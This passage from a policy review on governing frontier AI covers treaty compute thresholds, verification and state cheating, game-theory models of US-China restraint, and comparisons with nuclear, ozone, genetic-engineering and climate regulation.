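Unlike Wilson's 2013 treaty, this treaty specifies what would bring a project under supervision. Ideally, it would also cover military models. Every existing AI law described so far excludes these models or lets governments exempt them.

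The main weakness is the tests. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet design tests that cover every dangerous ability, and that small changes in the wording of a question can alter the results. Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, adds that a worrying result can be ambiguous, because a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. He suggests experiments whose results would persuade a sceptic, such as a randomised trial of whether novices with AI can do the relevant laboratory work.

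The review also describes a dispute over whether officials or developers should bear the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that officials must show that a model is dangerous. Miotti and his co-author Akash Wasil want developers to show that it is safe, although they admit that developers cannot yet explain how their models reach conclusions. The conditional treaty is closer to their position, since the institutes must be convinced before work continues. That rule could stop nearly all frontier development until the science of testing improves, though it would add little to the companies' present tests if applied loosely.

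### Where to set the threshold

The proposed compute thresholds differ by a factor of up to 10,000. Miotti and Wasil suggested 10^21 FLOP, Tolga Bilge 10^23, Robert Trager and his colleagues 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI 10^25. The last column below assumes an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, doing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, one chip would do about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days.

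| Threshold (FLOP) | Proposed by | Covers which of GPT-3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1? | Chips needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Miotti and Wasil | All | One, for about a month |
| 10^23 | Bilge | All | About 30, for 100 days |
| 10^24 | Trager and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 | About 290, for 100 days |
| 10^25 | PauseAI | Llama 3.1 | About 2,900, for 100 days |

A treaty threshold of 10^21 floating-point operations of training compute would cover a single chip in an office. No inspectorate could enforce that, and most of the training runs it covered would be harmless. A threshold of 10^25 would give inspectors a manageable number of sites, but they would miss a model like DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with less compute than that.

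Bilge would also ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model, which anyone has been able to download since 2024, took more than that. Even a treaty that can stop new models has no good way to recall one that has been published.

The threshold would have to fall as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a run just under 10^25 FLOP would produce what once took 8 × 10^25. Miotti and Wasil propose reassessing the threshold at least once a year, and two researchers in the review propose doing so every couple of months.

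### What inspectors could see

War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* examines a narrower agreement than the conditional treaty. The United States and China would have to declare any training run above a certain size before it started, but neither would have to limit what it built. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that they could not secretly alter. A joint secretariat would compare the records with inventories of chips and ask for access if they didn't match.

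A state could cheat by hiding a cluster of chips or by dividing a training run among several companies and countries. It might also train a model further on chips it had declared for serving customers, since officials still disagree about whether a compute threshold should count further training. If its researchers found a more efficient algorithm, they could stay below the threshold and still build a model the treaty was meant to prevent.

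The satellite monitoring Miotti proposes would help least with smaller training runs. On the assumptions above, 2,900 chips would draw about four megawatts, which an ordinary industrial site can use without attracting attention. Records of chip sales are more promising because few factories make the chips, but they cover new chips better than those already in circulation. Chips that could report their own location or use need more research and might require replacing existing hardware.

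Better inspection also reveals more secrets. To confirm the size of a run, an inspector might need to see how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The inspector could then learn which sites do military work, how quickly the country could increase its computing power, and how a leading company trains its models. Cryptographic methods might let a chip confirm one fact about a run without revealing the rest, but according to War on the Rocks, it is still a conjecture that this would work against a determined state. AI also makes it easier to extract secrets from records that seem harmless, including old ones that an inspector has stored.

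Negotiations to ban all nuclear tests failed in 1963 over a similar problem. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year, while the Soviet Union offered three. They never agreed on the number or the other details, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. An equivalent compromise on AI would probably cover enormous commercial data centres but not military ones.

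### How earlier cheating came to light

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studies five security agreements for lessons about AI. The clearest warning is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff until 1991. The West learned the programme's scale from two scientists who defected. In 2002, an Iranian opposition group, rather than inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirmed the violations afterwards.

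Whistleblowers could be moderately helpful in enforcing an AI treaty, because a large training run involves many people who could report it. California's whistleblower protections may be a more useful model for a treaty than its small fines. Such protections would help less in China, where an engineer who reported a secret state project to foreigners would face severe punishment.

Inspections can detect a treaty violation without ending it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a suspected state cannot refuse an inspection called at 12 hours' notice. Syria still used chemical weapons after joining, and Russia protected it from action by the UN Security Council. Inspections can also stop for reasons unrelated to the treaty. In 2022, Russia halted inspections under New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, and later cited Western support for Ukraine. The treaty expired in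 February 2026.

Rules that need unanimous approval are hard to update. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and sensitive technology, revise its lists by consensus, and Russia has blocked changes since invading Ukraine. A compute threshold that could only be changed by consensus would soon be useless. The conditional treaty avoids this problem by letting the safety institutes set the threshold, though a government would be handing technical experts a decision with large military consequences.

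When the United States rejected a verification protocol for biological weapons in 2001, its ambassador argued that a cheat could still hide work at undeclared sites. A cheat could do the same under an AI treaty. The best reply is that verification only has to catch a violation before the cheat gains an advantage that others cannot reverse. That usually leaves years to detect a violation involving nuclear warheads, but nobody knows how long it would leave for AI, where a training run takes months.

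### Why a leading state would join

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. The companion article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026), proposes constraints that the two states could verify, report and audit.

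Whether restraint is rational depends on what each government expects from winning and how dangerous it thinks the race is. In a simple example with invented numbers, mutual restraint is worth 50 to each state, winning is worth 100, and a catastrophe costs 900. If *p* is the probability that racing causes a catastrophe, a state whose rival holds back does better by racing only if:

100(1 − *p*) − 900*p* > 50

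Racing to build advanced AI makes sense for a government if it puts the risk of catastrophe below 5 percent. A government that puts the risk at 10 percent should hold back, as long as it believes its rival will too. If the rival is racing anyway, holding back gives little protection, because the catastrophe could come from the rival's laboratory. Both governments might therefore want restraint and still race because neither can check on the other.

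If the winner gains a lasting monopoly on advanced AI worth 500, racing is better until the risk reaches about 32 percent. War on the Rocks makes the same point without numbers, arguing that a state has no reason to warn its rival if it expects a small lead to become permanent. So Martin and Kelly are right only if both governments take the danger seriously or doubt that a lead would last.

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Salib thinks the United States must therefore be willing to threaten to slow China's AI development to encourage a mutual deal. It could, for example, threaten tighter limits on chip exports. Like the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, these limits would target a narrow group of products and serve the agreement's own purpose, but China could retaliate. A deal that traded access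 to chips for inspections might give China more reason to comply, but it would reduce the American lead that made the threat possible.

Scholefield and colleagues think shared benefits and trade are the most promising incentives. Poorer countries might well join in return for access to advanced AI, as the IAEA's members receive help with nuclear energy. That offer does little to attract the United States and China, which already have the technology. The existing talks between them cannot solve this problem either. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) treats the talks as confidence-building measures, which reduce the chance of a misunderstanding but do not limit what either side builds.

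### An agency without the leaders

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access. They also asked UN member states to "explore" an international institution that would set standards, enable verification, and bring governments together when AI crossed certain capability thresholds. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports 22 leaders at the launch and notes that the statement is not binding and does not define the thresholds. More than 30 leaders had endorsed it by the end of October.

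According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, the statement does not directly call for a slowdown. It also leaves open what would happen after the governments met. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed at the launch. The United States and China matter most because an agency needs access to their laboratories. At the UN that week, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

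The IAEA, an obvious model for an AI agency, inspects nuclear sites and reports violations to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. A similar AI agency would report American or Chinese violations to a council where both countries have a veto. Existing bodies can't do the job either. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) points out that the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban has 193 member states but cannot make an AI company show it the results of any test. An agency with a right to see those results would be an improvement even if it could not punish anyone.

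*Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for proceeding without the two leading powers. Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would let companies sell AI in their combined markets only after safety tests and independent audits. These countries would also share testing facilities and an incident reporting system, and prepare common red lines for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

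This plan has the best chance of starting soon, since the United States and China do not have to join. Their companies would comply if losing sales would cost them more than the tests. But two of the suggested members, India and Japan, had not signed the leaders' statement at its launch, and an American threat of tariffs could divide the group. Inspectors would mainly check the products on sale, so a company could pass every test while keeping a more dangerous model in-house, where the incidents of 2026 began. The audits would have to cover internal models to close this gap, and the United States could still use export controls to block access.

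### Concentrated power and lost benefits

Several treaty proposals would let a single international laboratory build models that are too dangerous for companies to build. If advanced AI is as powerful as treaty supporters believe, whoever ran this laboratory would have extraordinary power, and no rival laboratory could check its work. Scholefield and colleagues reject any exemption for such an institute, which seems wise. Their treaty still gives a lot of power to the safety institutes, whose decision to pause one company's model could be worth billions to that company's competitors.

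Fist and colleagues similarly would avoid national rules that could concentrate power in a few companies or put more cautious laboratories at a disadvantage. A freeze at the present level could do both by protecting the companies already ahead. Supporters of controls can reply that the AI race also concentrates power, since very few companies can afford to take part. Publishing the reasons for each pause and allowing appeals would reduce the risk of abuse, though some of the evidence would have to stay secret.

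How much benefit we lose by delaying AI depends mostly on the length of the delay. Suppose new AI models would save 100,000 lives a year through better medicine. A six-month pause would then lead to 50,000 deaths that AI could have prevented. If the pause is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people, it is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of that catastrophe by more than 0.05 percentage points. A 50-year ban would lead to five million deaths and would have to lower the probability by more than five points. These numbers are invented, but because the losses grow with the length of the delay, someone could reasonably support a short halt and agree with Marcus about a permanent one.

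A short pause may achieve nothing if developers spend it preparing to train the same model six months later. The requirements on developers during a pause therefore matter as much as its length. Most of these proposals would leave existing models in use, so hospitals and laboratories could keep working out how to use them.

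## Why the three fields are regulated differently

Most proposals for regulating AI borrow from rules that governments wrote for other dangers, such as uranium or CFCs. Whether those rules would work for AI depends partly on why governments adopted them and why some failed. The table compares the main cases on the five questions. The entries on AI and the Clean Air Act are current as of December 2026.

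| Case | What is covered? | At what stage? | What must be done? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, US, 1976 | Federally funded experiments | Before the experiment | Use the assigned containment | University committee, NIH | Loss of funding |
| Heritable editing, China, 2018 | Pregnancies from edited embryos | Before the pregnancy | Not start one | Ethics committee | No specific penalty |
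| GM crops, US | Plants linked to pests; pesticides; food | Before field trials and some sales | Get a permit or notify; register pesticides | Three agencies | Fines, seizure |
| GM crops, EU, until 2028 | Organisms made by genetic engineering | Before trials, import and sale | Obtain authorisation | EU and national authorities | Withdrawal, national penalties |
| Cartagena Protocol | Modified organisms that cross borders | Before the first shipment | Notify and wait for consent | Importing country | No international fine |
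| Montreal Protocol | Listed chemicals | Production and trade | Follow the phase-out schedule | Treaty bodies; scientists | Possible loss of trade |
| Kyoto Protocol | Rich countries' greenhouse gases | Emission | Meet a target or buy allowances | Review teams, committee | A larger cut next time |
| Paris Agreement | Each country's own plan | Every five years | Submit a plan, take measures, report | Reviewers, committee | Questions and advice |
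| EU Emissions Trading System | Power, industry, some transport | Each year, after emission | Hand over a permit per tonne | Verifiers, national authorities | At least €100 per tonne |
| US Clean Air Act | Some new power plants | Building and operation | Meet emission standards | EPA, states | Fines, court orders |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models | Notification to use; testing disputed | For systemic risk: evaluate, reduce risks, report | AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; recall |
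| Chinese AI rules | Public generative AI services | Mainly before launch | Pass a security assessment | Internet regulators | Suspension, fines |
| California, SB 53 | Models above 10^26 FLOP | From the start of training | Publish and follow a safety framework | Attorney general; no compulsory audit | Up to $1 million |
| White House accord | Signatories' frontier models | Training and use | Nothing enforceable | Hired auditors, board committees | No penalty |
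| Council of Europe convention, once in force | AI's effects on human rights | System's life; most research left out | Assess and reduce risks | National bodies, parties | Discussion |
| US-China dialogue | Serious incidents, advanced models | Mainly after an incident | Alert each other | The two governments | No agreed consequence |

Strong and weak rules don't divide neatly by field. A Chinese chatbot needs official clearance before launch, while a country that misses its own Paris target may not have broken the treaty. A good explanation has to account for differences within each field as well as between fields. Each of the nine common explanations fits some rows of the table and contradicts others.

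### Public money and existing agencies

NIH could impose its containment rules in 1976 without waiting for Congress because it paid for the research. This explains the speed of the American response quite well, but not why a field gets rules at all. American and European governments also regulated GM crops, even though private companies developed them.

Public funding has also failed to give the US government control of the technologies it paid for. Vermeer describes how the government funded the early Internet, then deliberately handed control of it to private organisations. Through the National Science Foundation, the government also funded the academics who invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, asked the foundation to stop funding such work, without success. Grants can be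 used to restrict research only if the agency that awards them wants to restrict it.

Frontier AI fits this explanation, since no government could have stopped it by withholding grants. In an essay for Just Security, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman reports that academic institutions released most machine-learning models in 2014, but by 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant ones. He adds that in 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. To require reports from AI developers in 2023, President Biden had to use a defence statute.

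A government can also use an existing agency to regulate a new technology without passing a new law. The United States divided oversight of GM crops among three agencies, and China assigned generative AI to its internet regulator. In both cases, the choice of agency affected what the rules left out. USDA's authority covered plant pests, so its rules did not apply to a grass engineered without using a plant pest. The Chinese regulator polices online content, and its tests for chatbots mostly concern forbidden speech.

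The EU is a counterexample to this explanation because it wrote new laws for both GM organisms and AI and created an office to supervise frontier models. In the US, no agency was the obvious regulator for such models in 2022. That helps explain a delay, but Congress could have created an agency and had not done so by 2026.

### Physical things to inspect

Vermeer's report for RAND, an American research organisation, compares AI with four earlier technologies and assesses each for characteristics that affect how governments can control it.

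| Characteristic | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to competing | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that officials can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

In the 1960s President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade or so. Only ten have built them, and South Africa later gave up its weapons. Efforts to keep nuclear knowledge secret failed because of spies and rival scientists, so governments concentrated on things they could monitor, such as uranium, missiles and test explosions.

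Encryption did not depend on a physical material that governments could control, as nuclear weapons depend on uranium. The United States classed strong encryption products as munitions and restricted their export for about two decades. The restrictions probably slowed the products' spread, but determined users abroad obtained them anyway, and some evidence suggests that American software companies lost sales. Engineers also built deliberately weak versions for export, which contributed to security flaws that researchers were still finding in 2023.

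These cases suggest that lasting control needs both a recognised danger and something physical to control. Officials could have licensed the Internet's cables and servers, but few people saw a serious danger at the start. Two other cases weaken the pattern. He Jiankui worked with embryos, which are physical, yet he got around the rule against using them with one forged ethics approval. The greenhouse gases covered by Kyoto can be measured in tonnes, yet the treaty required little. A rule is easier to enforce when it covers something countable, but people still have to support having the rule.

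Vermeer concludes that no single regulatory model fits AI. If dangerous AI requires large resources and special hardware, a body like the nuclear inspectorate might suit it. If AI poses little danger, governments could leave most decisions to industry bodies, as they did with the Internet. If dangerous AI becomes cheap to build, he advises against aggressive controls like those on encryption and prefers norms that researchers and companies share, as in genetic engineering.

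The last recommendation is the least reassuring, because he also argues that shared norms depend on agreement about the risk, which AI researchers lack. Frontier AI could also become cheap as algorithms improve. A government might then spend years building an inspectorate for large data centres that developers no longer need.

### Chips and data centres

Chips and data centres are the best candidates for something regulators can count in AI. Chesterman notes that regulating computing power is appealing because officials could inspect it much as they inspect laboratories that handle dangerous substances. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, several of which recommend controlling advanced chips as governments control uranium.

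Some of these works acknowledge limits to the comparison between chips and uranium. Hidden chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. Controls on chips also do little about a model whose weights are already public, a problem with no direct equivalent for uranium.

A count of chips would also track harm less closely than a count of chemicals does. A tonne of a particular CFC does much the same damage whoever releases it, so a limit on tonnes is close to a limit on harm. But the same chips can train a weather model or a model that helps people break into computers. Counting chips can help a regulator decide which models to examine, which is roughly how the EU and California use their compute thresholds. Someone must still test those models, and reliable tests don't exist for every danger.

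### Agreement among experts

Scientific agreement helped governments tighten the Montreal Protocol, and Vermeer thinks it also helped the 1974 halt in recombinant DNA research. The biologists mostly agreed that the risks deserved attention, even when they disagreed about the precautions.

Governments have passed laws without agreement that the risk was real. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, while the largest producer still called the ozone theory speculative. Europe restricted GM crops although most scientists considered them safe, and it adopted duties for frontier AI while experts disagreed about whether loss of control was plausible. Agreement has not ensured sufficient action either, since climate scientists agree on the cause of warming but governments' plans still omit most of the needed emissions cuts.

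Agreement about risk probably matters most when restraint is voluntary. Biologists in 1974 had to be persuaded to pause some genetic engineering experiments, but a power station needs a permit whether or not its manager believes in climate change. Vermeer expects calls for a pause in AI to keep failing, as the 2023 letter did, unless people agree on the risk. This is a good argument against relying on a voluntary moratorium, but a weaker one against legislation.

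### Whether disasters produce regulation

Regulators don't always need a serious accident to act, though many people expect strict AI rules to follow one. NIH wrote its strictest rules on genetic engineering before anyone had been hurt, and the EU's duties for frontier developers applied a year before the hacks of 2026 came to light. But disasters can also influence regulation. Chesterman observes that governments negotiated the International Atomic Energy Agency while the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were still being felt, and that AI had produced no comparable harm when he wrote. Mad cow disease made Europeans less willing to trust assurances about GM food.

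Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on a much larger number of events in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*. They studied 85 countries, using a database of 10,976 floods, storms, earthquakes and other events. Governments had scored their own progress, from 1 to 5, on 22 measures to reduce disaster risk, and the researchers calculated how much each country's average score changed between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015. They then checked whether scores rose more in countries where events had been unusually frequent or severe by the country's own historical standards.

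The scores did not rise more in those countries, and the correlation was very weak and slightly negative. Chile and Japan both suffered economic losses far above their long-term averages, but Chile's score rose by 0.85 while Japan's did not change, even after the 2011 tsunami. This evidence is limited because governments graded themselves and eight years is a short period. Another international comparison found some association between disasters and better preparation, so the question remains open.

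Gun laws are a closer parallel to AI because both fields have products to restrict and an industry that may resist. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) analyzes 20,409 firearm bills and 3,199 laws from the 50 American states between 1990 and 2014. It compares changes in gun policy in states that had a mass shooting with those in other states over the same period.

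A mass shooting led to about 15 percent more gun bills the following year, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Laws that tightened gun control did not increase significantly, but laws that loosened it roughly doubled where Republicans controlled the legislature. The method cannot detect a response that occurred in every state at once. The people hired to classify the laws also disagreed about almost half of them, so the results on tightening and loosening cover only 37 percent of laws. Still, the study is fairly good evidence that a shocking event leads legislators to propose more bills but does not determine whether the law becomes stricter or looser.

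Disasters can even delay action. *Focusing attention, defocusing policy* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) proposes that a disaster makes voters more worried about the climate but also uses up the money and administrative effort that new policy requires. It gives the example of eight storms that hit Western Europe in 1990. Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, which had the largest increase in storms relative to their own averages, passed fewer laws to reduce emissions over the next decade than 12 other countries did.

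Galanis and colleagues say this comparison illustrates their theory but does not test it. No country in either group had passed such a law in the 1980s, so there was little earlier record to compare. Counting laws also gives a minor measure the same weight as a carbon tax, which Finland and Denmark were among the first countries to adopt. The theory's mechanism would apply to an AI accident only if the accident was expensive to repair, and the known incidents of 2026 apparently were not.

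*Political Cleavages and Changing Exposure to Global Warming* (2024) examines laws to reduce emissions in 155 countries from 1990 to 2020. Only governments in places facing the greatest future damage from warming responded to climate disasters by passing such laws. This fits the argument that states act on what they expect to gain or lose, since disasters seem to prompt action by governments that already had a strong reason to act.

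The American response to the attack on Hugging Face resembles the response to mass shootings. The attack prompted investigations and many proposals, but an administration that disliked regulation chose a voluntary accord. A worse accident might change this, and supporters of regulation should have a bill ready in case it does, though they should not count on it.

### Substitutes and the cost of compliance

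The availability of substitutes explains a good deal about the ozone treaty, because manufacturers could replace CFCs and sometimes profit from doing so. It is also consistent with Europe's treatment of GM crops, since European farmers already had conventional seed and refusing the new varieties took away nothing they were using. Encryption was the opposite case. Banks and online shops had no good alternative to it, so they pressed for the controls to end.

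A company that wants the most capable AI has no obvious substitute for training a larger or better model. Reporting an accident costs it far less than giving up that model. The cost explanation therefore predicts that governments will adopt reporting duties well before limits on capability, as the EU, California and New York have done.

The federal record contradicts it. President Trump revoked even the 2023 reporting duty, whose cost to developers can hardly have been the main objection.

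### Private knowledge and the fear of falling behind

Chesterman gives three reasons why governments have done so little about AI despite discussing it so much. Power has moved from public to private hands, most states fear that strict rules would drive innovation elsewhere, and global institutions are bad at solving shared problems. He concludes that the companies most able to restrain AI have the least interest in doing so. His account described 2023 well, but each cause has exceptions.

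AI companies know more about their models than any regulator does. Pioneer also knew more about its genetically modified maize 1507 than the European authorities did, and the law dealt with this by requiring the company to supply evidence before it could sell the seed. This gap in knowledge is a serious obstacle only where a company can release a product without answering the regulator's questions.

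*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes how one AI developer might cut its safety testing to release a model sooner, which would press others to do the same. All of them could end up testing less than they would like. Drug companies also compete to be first, but they rarely compete by cutting safety, because they need official approval and face large legal claims and a ruined reputation if a medicine harms people. Grey and Segerie argue that AI developers mostly lack such constraints. The competitive pressure to cut testing is therefore partly a result of weak regulation, as well as a cause of it.

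Fear of losing innovation is consistent with the White House's opposition to state AI laws and the US Senate's opposition to Kyoto. It fits China less well, because Chinese officials vet public chatbots even as the country tries to catch up with American developers. The EU also adopted its AI Act despite warnings from its own companies. Chesterman allows for both exceptions, describing China and the EU as large enough or single-minded enough to impose tough controls. Commercial worries still weakened the rules in both places. China exempted research that did not reach the public, and the EU postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk uses.

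His third cause is the weakest explanation for the lack of national rules. The failures of climate diplomacy may discourage an AI treaty, but Congress could require American developers to run safety tests without one. The Montreal Protocol also shows that a global agreement can work when countries have reasons to comply. For AI, those reasons depend heavily on what each country believes about the danger and about its rivals.

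### A state's decision on an AI limit

Sunstein compared what the United States would pay and gain under the ozone and Kyoto treaties, both if it acted alone and if every country took part. The same comparison is possible for a treaty that limits the size of AI training runs. As an invented example, suppose there are two leading states, and each would lose 20 in benefits by observing the limit and 1,000 in a catastrophe.

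Let *p* be a state's estimate of the probability of catastrophe if neither state observes the limit. One reckless developer may be enough to cause the catastrophe, so the probability falls only to 0.9*p* if one state observes the limit, but to 0.1*p* if both do. The gain is then 1,000 × 0.1*p* if one state observes the limit alone and 1,000 × 0.9*p* if both do.

Holding back under the treaty costs a state 20. A state that puts the risk at 1 percent gains at most 9 from the treaty, so it should refuse. At 5 percent, holding back is worth 5 if the state does it alone and 45 if its rival does too, so it should hold back only if it expects its rival to do the same. At 25 percent, holding back is worth 25 even if the rival does not, so the state should do it either way.

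If *q* is the probability that the rival will comply, the expected gain from complying is:

1,000*p* × [0.8*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*)]

The 0.8 is the fall from 0.9*p* to 0.1*p* when the rival also holds back, and the 0.1 is the fall from *p* to 0.9*p* when it does not. The table subtracts the cost of 20.

| State's estimate of the risk | Rival certain to cheat | 50% chance that the rival complies | 90% chance that the rival complies |
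|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −19 | −15.5 | −12.7 |
| 5% | −15 | +2.5 | +16.5 |
| 25% | +5 | +92.5 | +162.5 |

At a 5 percent risk, a state should comply if it thinks there is more than about a 43 percent chance that its rival will. Inspections could raise its estimate above that threshold. A moderately worried state wants to comply once it trusts its rival, so a treaty might need good verification more than penalties. This is a more hopeful result than in climate policy, where a country benefits from other countries' cuts whether or not it makes its own.

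The result depends on how much a state loses by holding back. If it also gives up the chance of a lasting lead, the loss might be 40 instead of 20. A state that puts the risk at 5 percent would then gain nothing by complying, even if it were certain that its rival would comply. If the loss were any larger, the state would do better to cheat, and the treaty would need a penalty after all.

Nuclear history is roughly consistent with this. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. Hatz reports the view that the Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The superpowers agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 once each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading. Intense rivals can therefore reach an agreement, but this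 one let both superpowers keep their weapons, so it is a poor precedent for asking the leading states to limit themselves.

### The speed of technology

Legislation often lags behind technology. The first draft of the EU's AI Act largely missed general-purpose models, and the EU's 2001 directive on GM organisms predated CRISPR. Vermeer gives the example of the Internet, whose designers might have made censorship harder by building its address system differently at the start. By the time the problem was clear, the system was difficult to change.

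Governments can regulate quickly. China's rules for generative AI took effect less than nine months after the release of ChatGPT. For a time, NIH revised its guidelines about every three months, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten existing limits without negotiating a new treaty. Speed is mainly a problem where a statute or treaty fixes the technical details and nobody has the authority to change them.

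Chesterman notes that Collingridge saw more promise in keeping decisions flexible or reversible than in trying to predict harms. This approach suits deployment rules, which an agency can amend after an accident, but it is less useful for a published model or an escaped system, which regulators cannot recall.

### Limits of the comparison

With nine explanations and sixteen rows in the table, a determined writer can find a combination that supports almost any conclusion. The cases also influenced one another. The climate negotiators of 1992 had the ozone treaties as a precedent, and the people who called for an AI pause in 2023 cited genetics. The sixteen rows therefore provide much less evidence than sixteen independent experiments would.

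The cases are also unusually famous. People remember the Montreal Protocol because it worked, and they remember He Jiankui because the rules against his experiment failed to stop him. A more representative sample would include technologies that experts feared for a few years before they proved harmless, and others that agencies controlled without much public argument. Without them, it is hard to estimate how often early warnings are right or early rules are a waste of effort.

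Hatz reports similar criticisms from researchers who use the nuclear comparison. Nobody can rerun history to check whether governments would have agreed to protect the ozone layer without substitutes for CFCs, and the surviving records may be biased. She also lists differences that critics think invalidate the analogy, including AI's many ordinary uses and the large role of private companies.

Even a careful comparison depends on how the researcher defines the case. Vermeer marks genetic engineering as having no military use because he leaves out biological weapons and describes policy at the time of Asilomar. Wilson's main example of the danger from bioengineering was an altered flu virus. If Vermeer had included such work, he would have marked military use as "yes", and genetic engineering would look more like nuclear technology.

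Advocates also choose historical comparisons that support their positions. Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested an agency like the one for nuclear energy, while supporters of a pause prefer the moratoria in genetics as a model. Supporters of open AI models ask for the openness and broad access that people associate with the early Internet. Vermeer chose his four technologies mainly because influential people were already citing them, so his sample reflects the debate as well as the history.

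Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where AI and nuclear technology differ. It provides concepts such as deterrence and examples of failed plans to avoid, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The analogy is a reasonable way to generate ideas but a poor way to test them, because similarities and differences both count as lessons. Anyone who claims that AI needs an inspectorate like the one for nuclear technology should say in advance which differences between chips and uranium would show that the claim is wrong.
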